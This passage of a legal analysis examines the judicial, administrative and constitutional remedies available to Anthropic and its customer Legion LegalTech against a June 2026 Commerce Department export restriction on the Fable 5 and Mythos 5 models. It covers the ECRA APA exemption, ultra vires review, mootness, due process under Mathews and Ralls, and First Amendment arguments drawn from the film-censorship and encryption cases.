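Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, exempts "the functions exercised" under the statute from most of the APA, including its sections on notice and comment, hearings and licences. The most serious loss for a developer is sections 701 to 706, which let people sue an agency and ask for arbitrary-and-capricious review. The exemption does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so a company can still request records, though the government can withhold classified ones.

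A recent case about a different list gives an idea of what exporters lose. In *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), a Chinese drone maker challenged its place on the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies". ECRA doesn't govern that list, so DJI could argue that the evidence was weak and the explanation poor. In August it won a partial reversal from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies. Anthropic could have made both arguments about the June 12 letter, but section 4821 blocks the ordinary way of making them.

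The exemption is much older than ECRA. *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, Cordell's study from the end of the Cold War, found it in only one of the major export-control statutes, the one that Commerce administered. The reasoning was that the President must act quickly abroad and that judges know little about foreign policy. Cordell wanted Congress to drop the exemption. He thought judges could check whether Commerce had obeyed the statute without ruling on policy, and that the threat of review would make officials document their decisions more carefully.

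Congress had softened the exemption in the 1979 Act. In the version in force in 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), Congress said it intended BIS to propose its rules and take public comments before they took effect, "to the extent practicable". If a rule had to take effect at once, Congress wanted BIS to take comments afterwards and reissue it. This protection was weak because the same section stopped exporters from suing under the APA to enforce it.

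Section 4821 has no such statement. It keeps only the requirement that the President tell two congressional committees in advance about proposed amendments to the EAR and explain them. Section 4817 of ECRA requires a comment period, but only for identifying emerging technologies. Even the duty to tell Congress probably doesn't apply to an is-informed letter, because BIS's procedures for its End-User Review Committee, reproduced by CustomsMobile, describe these letters as a way of telling a company individually "instead of by EAR amendment".

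### An appeal inside BIS

*Part 756* of the EAR allows anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ask the under secretary who runs the agency to reconsider it. That wording seems to cover customers as well as the company that received the notice. BIS excludes some actions from this procedure, such as new regulations, penalties and decisions on requests to leave the Entity List, but it does not exclude is-informed letters, so a company can probably appeal one.

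BIS might still object that the letter was effectively a regulation. The committee's procedures are a good answer, since they treat a letter as an alternative to changing the regulations. BIS might also argue that Lutnick took the action himself by signing the letter. That would be awkward, because he had directed Anthropic to BIS's own portal to apply for a licence. Anthropic could have avoided both objections by applying for a licence and appealing the refusal, but it would have had to wait for the refusal.

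The under secretary must receive a written appeal within 45 days of the date on the notice, which for the June 12 letter meant July 27. A customer has the same deadline, although BIS does not send customers the notice. The company can ask for an informal hearing, but the under secretary can refuse. He can also consider documents that the company has never seen. He must decide "within a reasonable time", which could be weeks or months, and his decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he agrees to suspend it.

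An appeal by Anthropic would have gone to Under Secretary Kessler, who would have had to overrule his superior, Lutnick. Anthropic therefore had little reason to expect to win. But the under secretary must give his reasons in writing, so an appeal would at least have produced a fuller explanation from Commerce than Lutnick's letter.

The 1979 Act had a faster procedure for one kind of emergency order, which banned a person from exporting to prevent an imminent violation. Commerce could issue the order without a hearing, but it had to identify the violation and explain why it had not held a hearing first. If the person appealed, an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside an agency, had 10 working days to make a recommendation, and the Secretary had five more to decide. The D.C. Circuit could then strike down the order if it was arbitrary. The order lapsed after 180 days unless Commerce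 offered a hearing and then renewed it. Congress evidently thought that an agency could review an emergency order against one exporter in about three weeks. Lutnick's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so even this procedure might not have produced a decision until they were ending.

### Claims outside the APA

Section 4821 exempts Commerce from the APA but not from the Constitution. Cordell concluded that the similar wording of the 1979 Act left exporters free to bring constitutional claims in federal court. He expected few such claims, because nobody has a general constitutional right to trade abroad. A developer's chances would depend on how much notice and explanation the Constitution requires in an emergency.

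The other claim that survives is that the agency acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers, and an exporter has won on that claim. Commerce accused the exporter, Dart, of sending restricted machinery to Czechoslovakia without a licence. An administrative law judge dismissed the charges, but an assistant secretary reversed that decision, fined Dart $150,000 and took away its export privileges for 15 years. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit held that the assistant secretary had no power to reverse the judge's decision, because the 1979 Act let the department only "affirm, modify, or vacate" it.

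Dart could point to specific words that an official had ignored. Companies with a less clear-cut complaint usually lose. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), Commerce had put a company with a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region on the Entity List for using forced labour. The company denied using forced labour and also argued that the passage of ECRA that requires the Secretary to list foreign parties covers threats such as weapons and terrorism but does not mention human rights.

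The court answered that another paragraph, section 4813(a)(16), lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out ECRA unless the law prohibits it. The judges required the company to show three things:

- Congress had not expressly ruled out review.
- The company had no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
- Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute.

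An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough to win an ultra vires claim. The court also gave Commerce extra deference because the case involved national security and foreign policy. It doubted that a company could ever bring an ultra vires claim over an agency's breach of its own regulations. It refused to examine whether Commerce had enough evidence or had properly explained its decision, because that would have restored the review Congress had removed.

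The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of ultra vires claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a local landowner had challenged a licence to store spent nuclear fuel, arguing that the commission had no power to grant it. Six justices held that the two could not sue. They said this ultra vires claim was really "a typical statutory-authority argument", and compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The three dissenters would have let the case go ahead, but on other grounds.

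### How the arguments against the letter would fare

These cases change which arguments against the June 12 letter are strongest. The objection that Lutnick stretched section 744.22 to cover every foreign person was one of the best on the merits, but section 744.22 is a regulation, and the D.C. Circuit doubts it can hear such a claim. The complaint that Lutnick gave no facts is weaker still, because the court does not review an agency's evidence in these cases.

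A court would probably consider the argument that remote use is not an export, because it concerns the statute itself. Commerce could reply that this is an ordinary disagreement about what "export" means, roughly the kind of argument that failed in the nuclear case. It could also rely on section 4813(a)(16), although Lutnick did not cite it. That provision, which allows other actions to carry out the export law, helps Commerce less here than it did against the mill. Nobody in the mill's case doubted that Commerce was restricting exports, but a power to carry out an export law is a poor basis for controlling something that is not an export.

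Challengers also could not rely on the Remote Access Security Act. The court rejected the mill owner's argument that a pending bill would have been pointless if Commerce already had the power it claimed.

The claims most likely to meet the test rest on section 4817, because its identification process and its ban on controlling informational materials are specific commands. If a court found that Commerce had ignored either one, the violation would be close to the one in Dart's case. But Commerce could still defend the letter under section 744.22, where neither command applies.

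Some lawyers expect courts to become less deferential anyway. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, Moloney (2025) thinks the change is a particular concern for BIS because the agency relies on broad terms such as "national security". The change may matter less for letters like this one, because the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright* on the APA's section on judicial review, which section 4821 excludes, and the D.C. Circuit had already held that ultra vires review is harder on challengers than *Chevron* was.

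A company that wins may not gain much either. Cordell points out that a court would only send the matter back to Commerce, which could then make the same decision by a lawful procedure. In June, Commerce could have written a new letter that relied on section 744.22 alone and included some facts.

### The hearing that follows a violation

A party gets the fullest hearing when Commerce tries to punish it. Section 4821 makes an exception for ECRA's civil penalties, so BIS must give notice of the charges and offer a hearing on the record before an administrative law judge, where it must prove that a violation took place. If Anthropic had kept serving foreign customers and BIS had charged it, Anthropic could have argued that there was no export and therefore no violation, and the judge would have had to address that argument.

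To get this hearing, Anthropic would first have had to disobey the letter. If Commerce treated each of a million foreign customers as a separate violation, the penalty could reach $300 billion, based on the 2021 maximum of $300,000 per violation. A good-faith belief that remote use is not an export might not protect Anthropic, because Commerce enforces some export rules without proof of fault. The D.C. Circuit (2022) considered such a rule in a case brought by FedEx. FedEx had paid $500,000 to settle charges over shipments to France and Pakistan, according to the U.S. District Court that first heard the case, and sued the following year. It argued that Commerce could not punish a carrier for helping an exporter break the rules unless the carrier knew it was doing so. The appeals court held that Commerce's interpretation was not ultra vires (beyond its legal authority), according to Justia's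 summary of *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

Deliberate disobedience is worse, because a wilful violation is a crime. The Justice Department applies this to orders and licences as well as regulations. A company that ignored a letter in order to test it in court would struggle to argue that the violation was not wilful. A criminal defendant gets a jury and a high standard of proof, but few executives would risk 20 years in prison for those protections.

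ECRA may also give a company less recourse after the hearing than the old law did. The 1979 Act gave the company 15 days to appeal a penalty to the D.C. Circuit, which could set aside findings that lacked substantial evidence. Section 4821 contains no equivalent. Under the old Act, a company could also refuse to pay and make Commerce sue for the money, and a court would then decide liability afresh. Cordell thought this option was of little use, because Commerce could take away the company's export privileges instead.

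### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells software for drafting court documents to lawyers, relied on Fable 5 to develop its product. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June 2026, 11 days after the letter, the company sued the government in federal court in Washington, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Anthropic was not a party.

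MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, but section 4817 carries over IEEPA's protection for informational materials. The APA claim would probably have failed first. Legion would have had to argue that the letter was so far outside ECRA that section 4821 did not cover it, and the D.C. Circuit applies the ultra vires test to that sort of argument.

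Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive. It also planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Commerce from enforcing the letter while the case went on. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes the company's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". Before granting an injunction, a court considers whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm, whether it is likely to win, whether the balance of hardship is in its favour, and the public interest. In the Xinjiang case the D.C. Circuit held that a company must raise at least a serious legal question, however badly it is suffering. Legion could probably have done so on section 4817, but the court would have weighed its lost business against a claim of national security.

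### Whether a customer can sue

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and that a court order can remedy. Legion's injury is easy to see, and the company strengthened its claim to standing by citing a contract that gave it the right to use Fable 5.

Commerce could have argued that Anthropic caused the loss to Legion's American staff, whom the letter did not cover. That argument would probably have failed, because courts let plaintiffs sue over harm caused by a third party's predictable reaction to a government order. It also would not have applied to Legion's Canadian developers, whom the restriction covered as written. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) says the order seemed "almost calculated to produce" a plaintiff like Legion. A customer with only American staff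 would have had a harder case.

Anthropic had objected to the directive and wanted its models back online, so it would very likely have restored access if a judge had cancelled the directive.

### When the restriction ends first

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued. The case could then be dismissed as moot, because federal courts decide only live disputes. Legion had asked for the directive to end. Once it had ended and Legion had its model back, a judge would normally have nothing left to order.

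Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), dated 31 July, quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of Lutnick's withdrawal letter came from one side of the dispute.

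Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. A defendant, including the government, can't end a case just by stopping what it was doing. It must also show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep suing over the No Fly List after officials had taken him off it. They had promised not to put him back on it based on the information they then had, but had not ruled out doing so if he behaved in a similar way later.

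Lutnick's position on 30 June was much like theirs, because he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Commerce could have answered that it lifted the controls because Anthropic had built a better safeguard, not because Legion had sued. The talks had started ten days before the suit. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Commerce would act differently the next time somebody found a jailbreak.

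A related exception covers government actions that are too short for a court to review and likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. An 18-day restriction meets the first condition, since the Xinjiang company was still appealing over a preliminary injunction two years after Commerce listed it. The second is harder to meet because Legion would have had to show that it was likely to lose access again itself. It could have argued this if it still depended on Fable 5, or if it also used OpenAI's models. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, raised a broader policy question when he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company such as OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*.

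BIS also applies mootness to the appeals it hears itself. In August 2022 it banned a group of exporters for 180 days, then let the ban lapse. One appeal against the ban reached BIS only in February 2026, and the under secretary dismissed it as moot in May, according to PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal*. The appellants had also asked for documents and a public correction, and got neither. They are not very sympathetic because they waited three years, but a developer that wanted Commerce to admit a mistake after lifting a restriction would face the same problem.

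### Why Anthropic might prefer to negotiate

Anthropic did not join Legion's suit. When reporters asked about it, the company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation, but section 4821 did not apply to that dispute.

Talks were also faster than a lawsuit. Anthropic's strongest evidence was technical, and its engineers could show Commerce officials a new safeguard and have them test it within days. A judge applying the ultra vires test would not have considered whether the safeguard worked.

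Anthropic also had much to lose from a long fight. Bove notes that it still relied heavily on federal contracts and had recently filed for a stock-market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Investors would worry about open hostility with the administration and about the risk that officials could switch off its models again. A court victory might have reduced the risk of another shutdown, but only if Anthropic won on a point that Commerce could not fix by writing a better letter. A loss would have given Commerce a precedent to support future letters.

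Legion had fewer reasons not to sue, since it had no part in the talks and a lawsuit was the most obvious way to put its case. But the outcome of the talks ended its lawsuit, and Commerce never had to defend the letter before a judge.

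## What notice, reasons and hearing does the Constitution require?

Constitutional claims survive the limits that Congress put on export lawsuits, so a judge could still have considered whether Lutnick gave Anthropic fair procedure on 12 June. The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause governs how the government may take someone's liberty or property. The First Amendment can require stricter procedure when people need official permission to publish. Due process is the more natural fit for an order that stops a product, but the First Amendment would help a developer more because it can force the government to go to court and prove its case.

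### Whether a developer has anything to protect

A company must first show that the government deprived it of a protected interest in liberty or property. If it can't, the court won't consider whether the procedure was fair. Exporters may well fail to show this, largely because the Supreme Court held in Buttfield v. Stranahan (1904), a case about tea imports, that no one has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

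In 1897 Congress banned imports of tea below a quality standard that the Treasury Secretary set with the help of tea experts. After inspectors rejected his tea, an importer argued that they had taken away a vested right to trade without giving him a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), holding that Congress has complete power over foreign commerce, so nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries that limits what Congress may exclude. Justice Edward White added that the inspectors had not taken property, because they were only finding out whether the tea met the conditions for a right to import it.

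Importers who already held permits also lost in the 1990s, when several sued over President Clinton's ban on arms imports from China. According to Small Arms Review, the trial court held that a permit did not give its holder a legitimate claim of entitlement, because the government heavily controls the arms trade. In *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Bryson (1996) upheld the dismissal of their suit for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears trade cases.

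Both cases concern imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the same power over trade in either direction, so the reasoning applies fairly easily to exports. However, the tea importer was much better informed than Anthropic. The Treasury kept samples of the standard teas at customs houses and sold them to dealers at cost, so he could compare his tea with a sample before he shipped it. He could also protest to a board that would examine the tea again.

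Exporters could once also cite a provision of the 1979 export act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix*. The provision, headed "Right of export", let officials require permission only to carry out the policies listed in the act. A right that a statute creates can count as property, but Congress did not carry this provision over into ECRA.

Developers have a better precedent in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought several wind-farm projects near restricted military airspace in Oregon in 2012. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, froze the projects, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. The government argued that Ralls had no protected interest because it had bought the projects knowing that the President might undo the purchase. The D.C. Circuit held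 that Ralls owned the projects outright under state law once the sale closed, and that the federal government could not weaken that ownership by warning that it might act later.

The judges contrasted Ralls with Dames & Moore, an American company that had used court orders to tie up Iranian assets in the United States. Unlike Ralls's interest, Dames & Moore's depended on the government's permission, because the company could tie up the assets only under a Treasury licence that officials could revoke at any time.

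Anthropic's position falls between the tea importer's and Ralls's. It owned its weights and servers and had contracts with its customers, and the D.C. Circuit in *Ralls* cited an older ruling that valid contracts are property. Going by BIS's advice on remote computing, Anthropic had not needed a licence to serve foreign customers, so unlike the arms importers it was not relying on revocable permission. Commerce would answer that Anthropic kept everything it owned and lost only the chance to trade with foreigners.

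That answer is stronger for foreign sales than for American customers, whose subscriptions were not foreign trade. Commerce could say that Anthropic chose to cut them off, but Lutnick reportedly told Amodei that taking the models offline was the goal. Commerce's answer also depends on remote use being an export. The tea importer lost because Congress had restricted his trade, and if ECRA does not cover remote use, Congress had not restricted Anthropic's trade. The constitutional claim would therefore raise the statutory dispute again.

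In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge in California wrote that the company had no notice or opportunity to respond, which "likely violated its due process rights" (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). However, that due process claim concerned a damaging official label, not trade with foreigners.

### The test for how much procedure is due

If Anthropic had a protected interest, the court would decide how much procedure the government owed it by weighing three considerations. They come from a case brought by George Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency asked him about his health, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and concluded that he had recovered. He argued that the government should have held a hearing before it stopped paying.

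Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, rejected that argument for the Supreme Court. A court should consider:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the additional safeguard.

In *Mathews*, which lawyers often cite to support acting first and holding the hearing later, the agency wrote to Eldridge with its reasons before it stopped his payments. Its procedures also gave him a summary of the evidence, access to his file and a chance to answer in writing before the payments stopped. He had to wait only for a hearing before a judge. A final decision usually took more than a year after payments stopped, but he would have received all the missed payments if he had won.

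### Weighing the loss of a deployed model

Anthropic lost the use of its newest products for 18 days. By its own count, they had hundreds of millions of users. Powell treated the length of a wrongful loss as important, and 18 days is short. But Lutnick had imposed the requirement "until further notice", so Anthropic could not know on 12 June when it would end. The government does not ordinarily repay a company for sales lost to a regulatory order, so a later victory would have been worth less to Anthropic than to Eldridge.

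On the other hand, Anthropic is a very large company and its other models stayed online. The Supreme Court has required a full hearing before a temporary loss only when the people affected were on welfare and might have had nothing to live on while they waited. A start-up whose only product is one model would be closer to that position than Anthropic was.

The likelihood of a mistake is harder to judge. Powell asked how often a procedure goes wrong in ordinary cases, so Anthropic could not win just by showing that Lutnick was wrong here. The risk seems low for the chip letters, because BIS mostly needs to know how powerful a chip is and which country it's going to. The decision to send a letter about a jailbreak depends on how far the technique reaches, what other models can do and whether a fix would work. Officials who hear only from the person who reported the problem are likely to get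 some of this wrong.

A written exchange would probably catch many of these mistakes. The Supreme Court held that written submissions were enough for Eldridge because his case depended on specialists' medical reports, not on whether a witness was lying. Security findings are similar. If Commerce had sent Anthropic the prompts and outputs, the company's engineers could have run the same prompts on other models and replied with results that CAISI could check. Anthropic did run such a comparison, but only after the models were offline.

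An exchange would help much less if the real worry was a customer with ties to China, because the evidence might be secret and Anthropic might know little about who was behind the account. But the company could still have told officials which accounts it had already closed.

The government's interest in preventing cyberattacks is as strong as any a court is likely to consider, but under *Mathews* a judge also weighs the burden of extra procedure. A formal hearing on 12 June would have delayed the restriction by days. Sending a page of specifics at the time of the 1 pm telephone call would have been little burden, since the letter did not arrive until 5:21 pm, and telling only the developer would not have tipped off attackers.

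On these facts, a court would probably not require a hearing before the order. It could well require officials to give a short written explanation, with the unclassified evidence, at about the time they made their demand.

### What *Ralls* adds

In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit set more definite requirements than the balancing test suggests. It held that due process requires the government, at the least, to tell an affected party about the official action, give it the unclassified evidence behind the action and let it rebut that evidence. The court took these requirements from cases about groups that the Secretary of State had listed as terrorist organisations. One of those groups, an Iranian opposition council, had lost only the use of a small bank account.

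The government argued that Ralls had already been heard, because the company had filed a written notice, met CFIUS officials, given them a presentation and answered their questions. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court found this insufficient because Ralls never learned what worried the officials and so could not address it. The appeals court also did not require Ralls to show that its response would have changed the President's mind.

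A company's due process rights have limits. The government may withhold classified evidence, and the President need not reveal his thinking on sensitive matters. The court would not review whether Ralls's wind farms threatened national security, and it left the President's order in place while Ralls received the unclassified evidence and responded. A developer that won on the same grounds would get the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, but its model might stay offline.

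| | Eldridge, 1972 | Ralls, 2012 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stood to lose | Disability payments | Wind-farm projects worth $6 million | Sales of two models |
| Reasons before the action | A letter explaining the finding | No explanation of the security concern | A "national security threat", by telephone |
| Evidence before the action | A summary, and access to the file | None | At most a verbal account of one bypass |
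| Chance to answer beforehand | In writing | Meetings and written arguments, without knowing the concern | Telephone calls over about four hours |
| Chance to answer afterwards | A full hearing, then the courts | Only after winning on appeal | Technical talks, and an appeal to BIS if it chose |
| If the government was wrong | Full back payment | Another decision by the government | The models return, without compensation |
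| Ruling | Constitutional | Unconstitutional | None |

Anthropic's case is weaker than Ralls's in one respect, because its staff had read a report they believed was the basis of the order and were discussing fixes with the responsible officials within days. Zafar (2026) wrote on 1 July, in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, that the company still had not learned why the restrictions began. That claim seems too strong for the jailbreak, since Anthropic could hardly have built a safeguard to satisfy Commerce without knowing what Commerce wanted blocked. It may be right about the reported suspicion of Chinese access, which Anthropic says the White House never raised in their discussions of the jailbreak. If that suspicion was part of the reason for the order, officials had to share any unclassified evidence they had for it, and the talks about safeguards did not make up for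 withholding it.

### Acting first and hearing the party afterwards

The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before they hear from the owner. In 1908 it approved Chicago's power to seize poultry from a cold-storage warehouse when inspectors considered it rotten, and left the warehouse to sue afterwards. Under *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), such a seizure is acceptable when it serves an important public interest, there is a special need for very prompt action, and a government official decides that it is necessary under a narrowly drawn law.

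Stopping cyberattacks is an important public interest, and Lutnick was a responsible official. Urgency is more doubtful, since the government has not published evidence that the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. But courts tend to accept an official's claim of urgency, at least for a few days. Commerce's case is weakest on the requirement of a "narrowly drawn law," because section 744.22 requires only an "unacceptable risk" and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person.

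The cases on terrorist organisations support the same conclusion. The D.C. Circuit ordinarily requires notice before the Secretary of State lists a group, but in 2001 it left open whether he could withhold all notice until after the listing if he showed that the particular case required it.

Once officials have restricted a model, they must give its owner a prompt hearing. The best comparison is *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York suspended a racehorse trainer's licence for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before any hearing. But state law did not guarantee a quick hearing, and officials could take up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before he got a decision. The Court held that this violated due process.

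BIS's appeal procedure has much the same weakness. It sets no fixed deadline, so an 18-day restriction would probably end before the under secretary ruled. Commerce's best answer would be that it met Anthropic on the Monday after the order and kept talking to it. Due process does not require a courtroom hearing, and such meetings can satisfy it if the company knows the case against it. But Commerce offered them by choice, and a smaller developer without a co-founder who could phone the Secretary could not count on the same treatment.

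In *Ralls*, the court required procedure before the President's final order. CFIUS had frozen the projects earlier with a temporary order, and the court did not decide whether Ralls should have had notice before that. A temporary CFIUS order lasts at most 90 days before it expires or the President replaces it, but Lutnick's letter had no end date. If a court treated the letter as temporary, Commerce could argue that *Ralls* did not require notice beforehand. If it treated the letter as final, the lack of evidence on 12 June would look much like the violation in *Ralls*.

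The D.C. Circuit also let Ralls keep challenging the temporary order even though it had lasted only 57 days. Ralls needed to show only "some likelihood" that the government would treat it the same way again, and its plans to buy more wind farms were enough. A developer that planned to release another powerful model could make a similar argument after a short restriction ended.

### Customers and foreign users

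Customers of a restricted AI model have a weak due process claim because the government did not act against them directly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's right to receive Medicare and Medicaid payments, and the residents would probably have had to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly.

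Legion could have argued that it was more than a bystander, because Commerce intended to cut off foreign users and Legion had Canadian developers and a contract for access. But Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic, and Legion's contract was also with Anthropic. A court would probably have followed the nursing-home case, though it might have let Legion sue on other grounds. That outcome makes some practical sense, because no agency could hold a hearing for every subscriber to a popular model. It also means customers depend on the developer to make their case, and Anthropic had its own reasons to settle.

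Foreign users' due process rights depend on where they are. The Fifth Amendment protects any "person", so Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco have these rights, although they would still have to show that the letter took something from them and not just from their employer. Foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the American Constitution, as the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2020. The D.C. Circuit has made an exception for foreign groups with property or a substantial presence in the United States, such as the Iranian council with its bank account. A subscriber in Brazil with no American property would have no claim. Foreign ownership is not itself a barrier, since Ralls was an American company with Chinese owners and won its case.

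### Free speech and the film censors

The law on licensing speech grew partly out of film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman, who managed a theatre in Baltimore, deliberately showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The justices reasoned that because a censor's job is to censor, he is likely to suppress too much if he has no deadline and no judge reviewing his decisions.

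The Supreme Court allowed states to review films in advance, but set conditions. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period. Until that court rules, the censor may only keep things as they are. The court must decide promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is one the state can lawfully ban.

An export licence for Fable 5 would have met none of these conditions. Agencies have 90 days to resolve an application, and no fixed limit applies once a disagreement reaches the President. BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal, so Anthropic would have had to prove that the risk was acceptable. Commerce never has to go to court, and section 4821 removes an applicant's ordinary way to seek judicial review. The *Freedman* conditions are also meant for films that have not opened yet, when a short delay preserves the status quo, but Fable 5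 had been public for three days, so switching it off changed the status quo.

Freedman's conditions apply only if the government is licensing protected expression. Nobody disputed that a film is speech, but it's less obvious for software.

### The encryption cases

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a military item. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and a trial judge agreed that the code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. The Commerce Department took over encryption controls in 1996, so the appeal concerned its Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

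In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel sided with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that programmers read and discuss source code much as mathematicians discuss equations. It also found that the export licensing rules failed the film-censorship conditions, because there was no deadline once an application reached the President, courts could not review a refusal, and BIS's predecessor could refuse whenever it thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. The majority kept its decision narrow, saying that much software is surely not expressive.

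The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999, when it agreed to rehear the appeal before more judges. Commerce relaxed its rules on published encryption code in January 2000, and the judges sent the case back without ruling again. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI, correctly says that *Bernstein* binds nobody, but it mistakenly says the government withdrew the case. It also says the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that object code, the version machines run, is speech, but the panel left that question open because Bernstein had published source code.

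Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he needed an export licence for most of them, although he could freely export a printed book chapter containing code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. The decision still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

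But the Sixth Circuit left open whether Junger could publish without a licence. Because source code also does things when a computer runs it, the court said that judges should apply intermediate scrutiny, a test for rules aimed at what speech does rather than what it says. The government must show that it has an important interest and that the harm it fears is real and not conjecture, and it must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. The court sent the case back to a trial judge because the rules had changed, and no judge ever applied the test to the old ones.

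Even *Junger* would help a developer considerably, because under intermediate scrutiny Commerce would have to produce evidence, which the court doesn't examine in an ultra vires case. Commerce would also have to explain why it needed to shut out British researchers and Anthropic's own engineers to keep a model from Russian military intelligence.

### Are weights or outputs speech?

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not the weights. They note that since *Bernstein*, courts have given less protection to software that is more functional. Weights seem very functional. No person writes them, few people can interpret them, and almost everyone who downloads them wants to run the model.

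The comparison to a musical score can also support the argument that weights are speech. Some researchers study weights directly to work out how a model represents ideas, and they publish weights so that colleagues can check and extend their work. The lawyer Preston Byrne argued in 2026 that models themselves are speech. An order against publishing a file of weights also looks more like a ban on publishing than an order restricting a service does. But most of this evidence concerns a small group of readers, and Commerce could restrict distribution to the public while leaving researchers free to exchange weights among themselves.

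Outputs are a better candidate. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, because the model is a tool for human expression, like a word processor. They do not think the model itself has speech rights. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the AI researcher Peter Henderson reached a broadly similar view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), and stressed users' rights to receive and use what a model writes. Peter Salib, another law professor, disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that nobody is speaking when a model answers, because the developer does not know what it will write and the user has not written it.

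Courts have barely begun to deal with this. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered a lawsuit over a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Conway said she was not prepared, so early in the case, to hold that they were, though she let the company assert its users' rights.

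The users' rights could matter more than the developer's. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee requested it in writing, because the law burdened Americans' right to receive it. An American customer who lost Fable 5 could rely on that case, although most customers' due process claims would fail under the nursing-home decision. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a court filing is also using it to speak. Commerce would answer that she could still use another model, including another of Anthropic's.

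### Whether the film-censorship conditions would apply

Commerce could concede that some speech was involved and still avoid the *Freedman* conditions. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city park did not have to meet those conditions when issuing permits for large gatherings, because officials based their decisions on matters such as crowding and damage, not on what anyone planned to say. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 because of its cyber capabilities, which have little to do with any message. The Court's January 2025 TikTok decision also helps Commerce. Congress had required the app's Chinese parent to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that this burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law on national security grounds.

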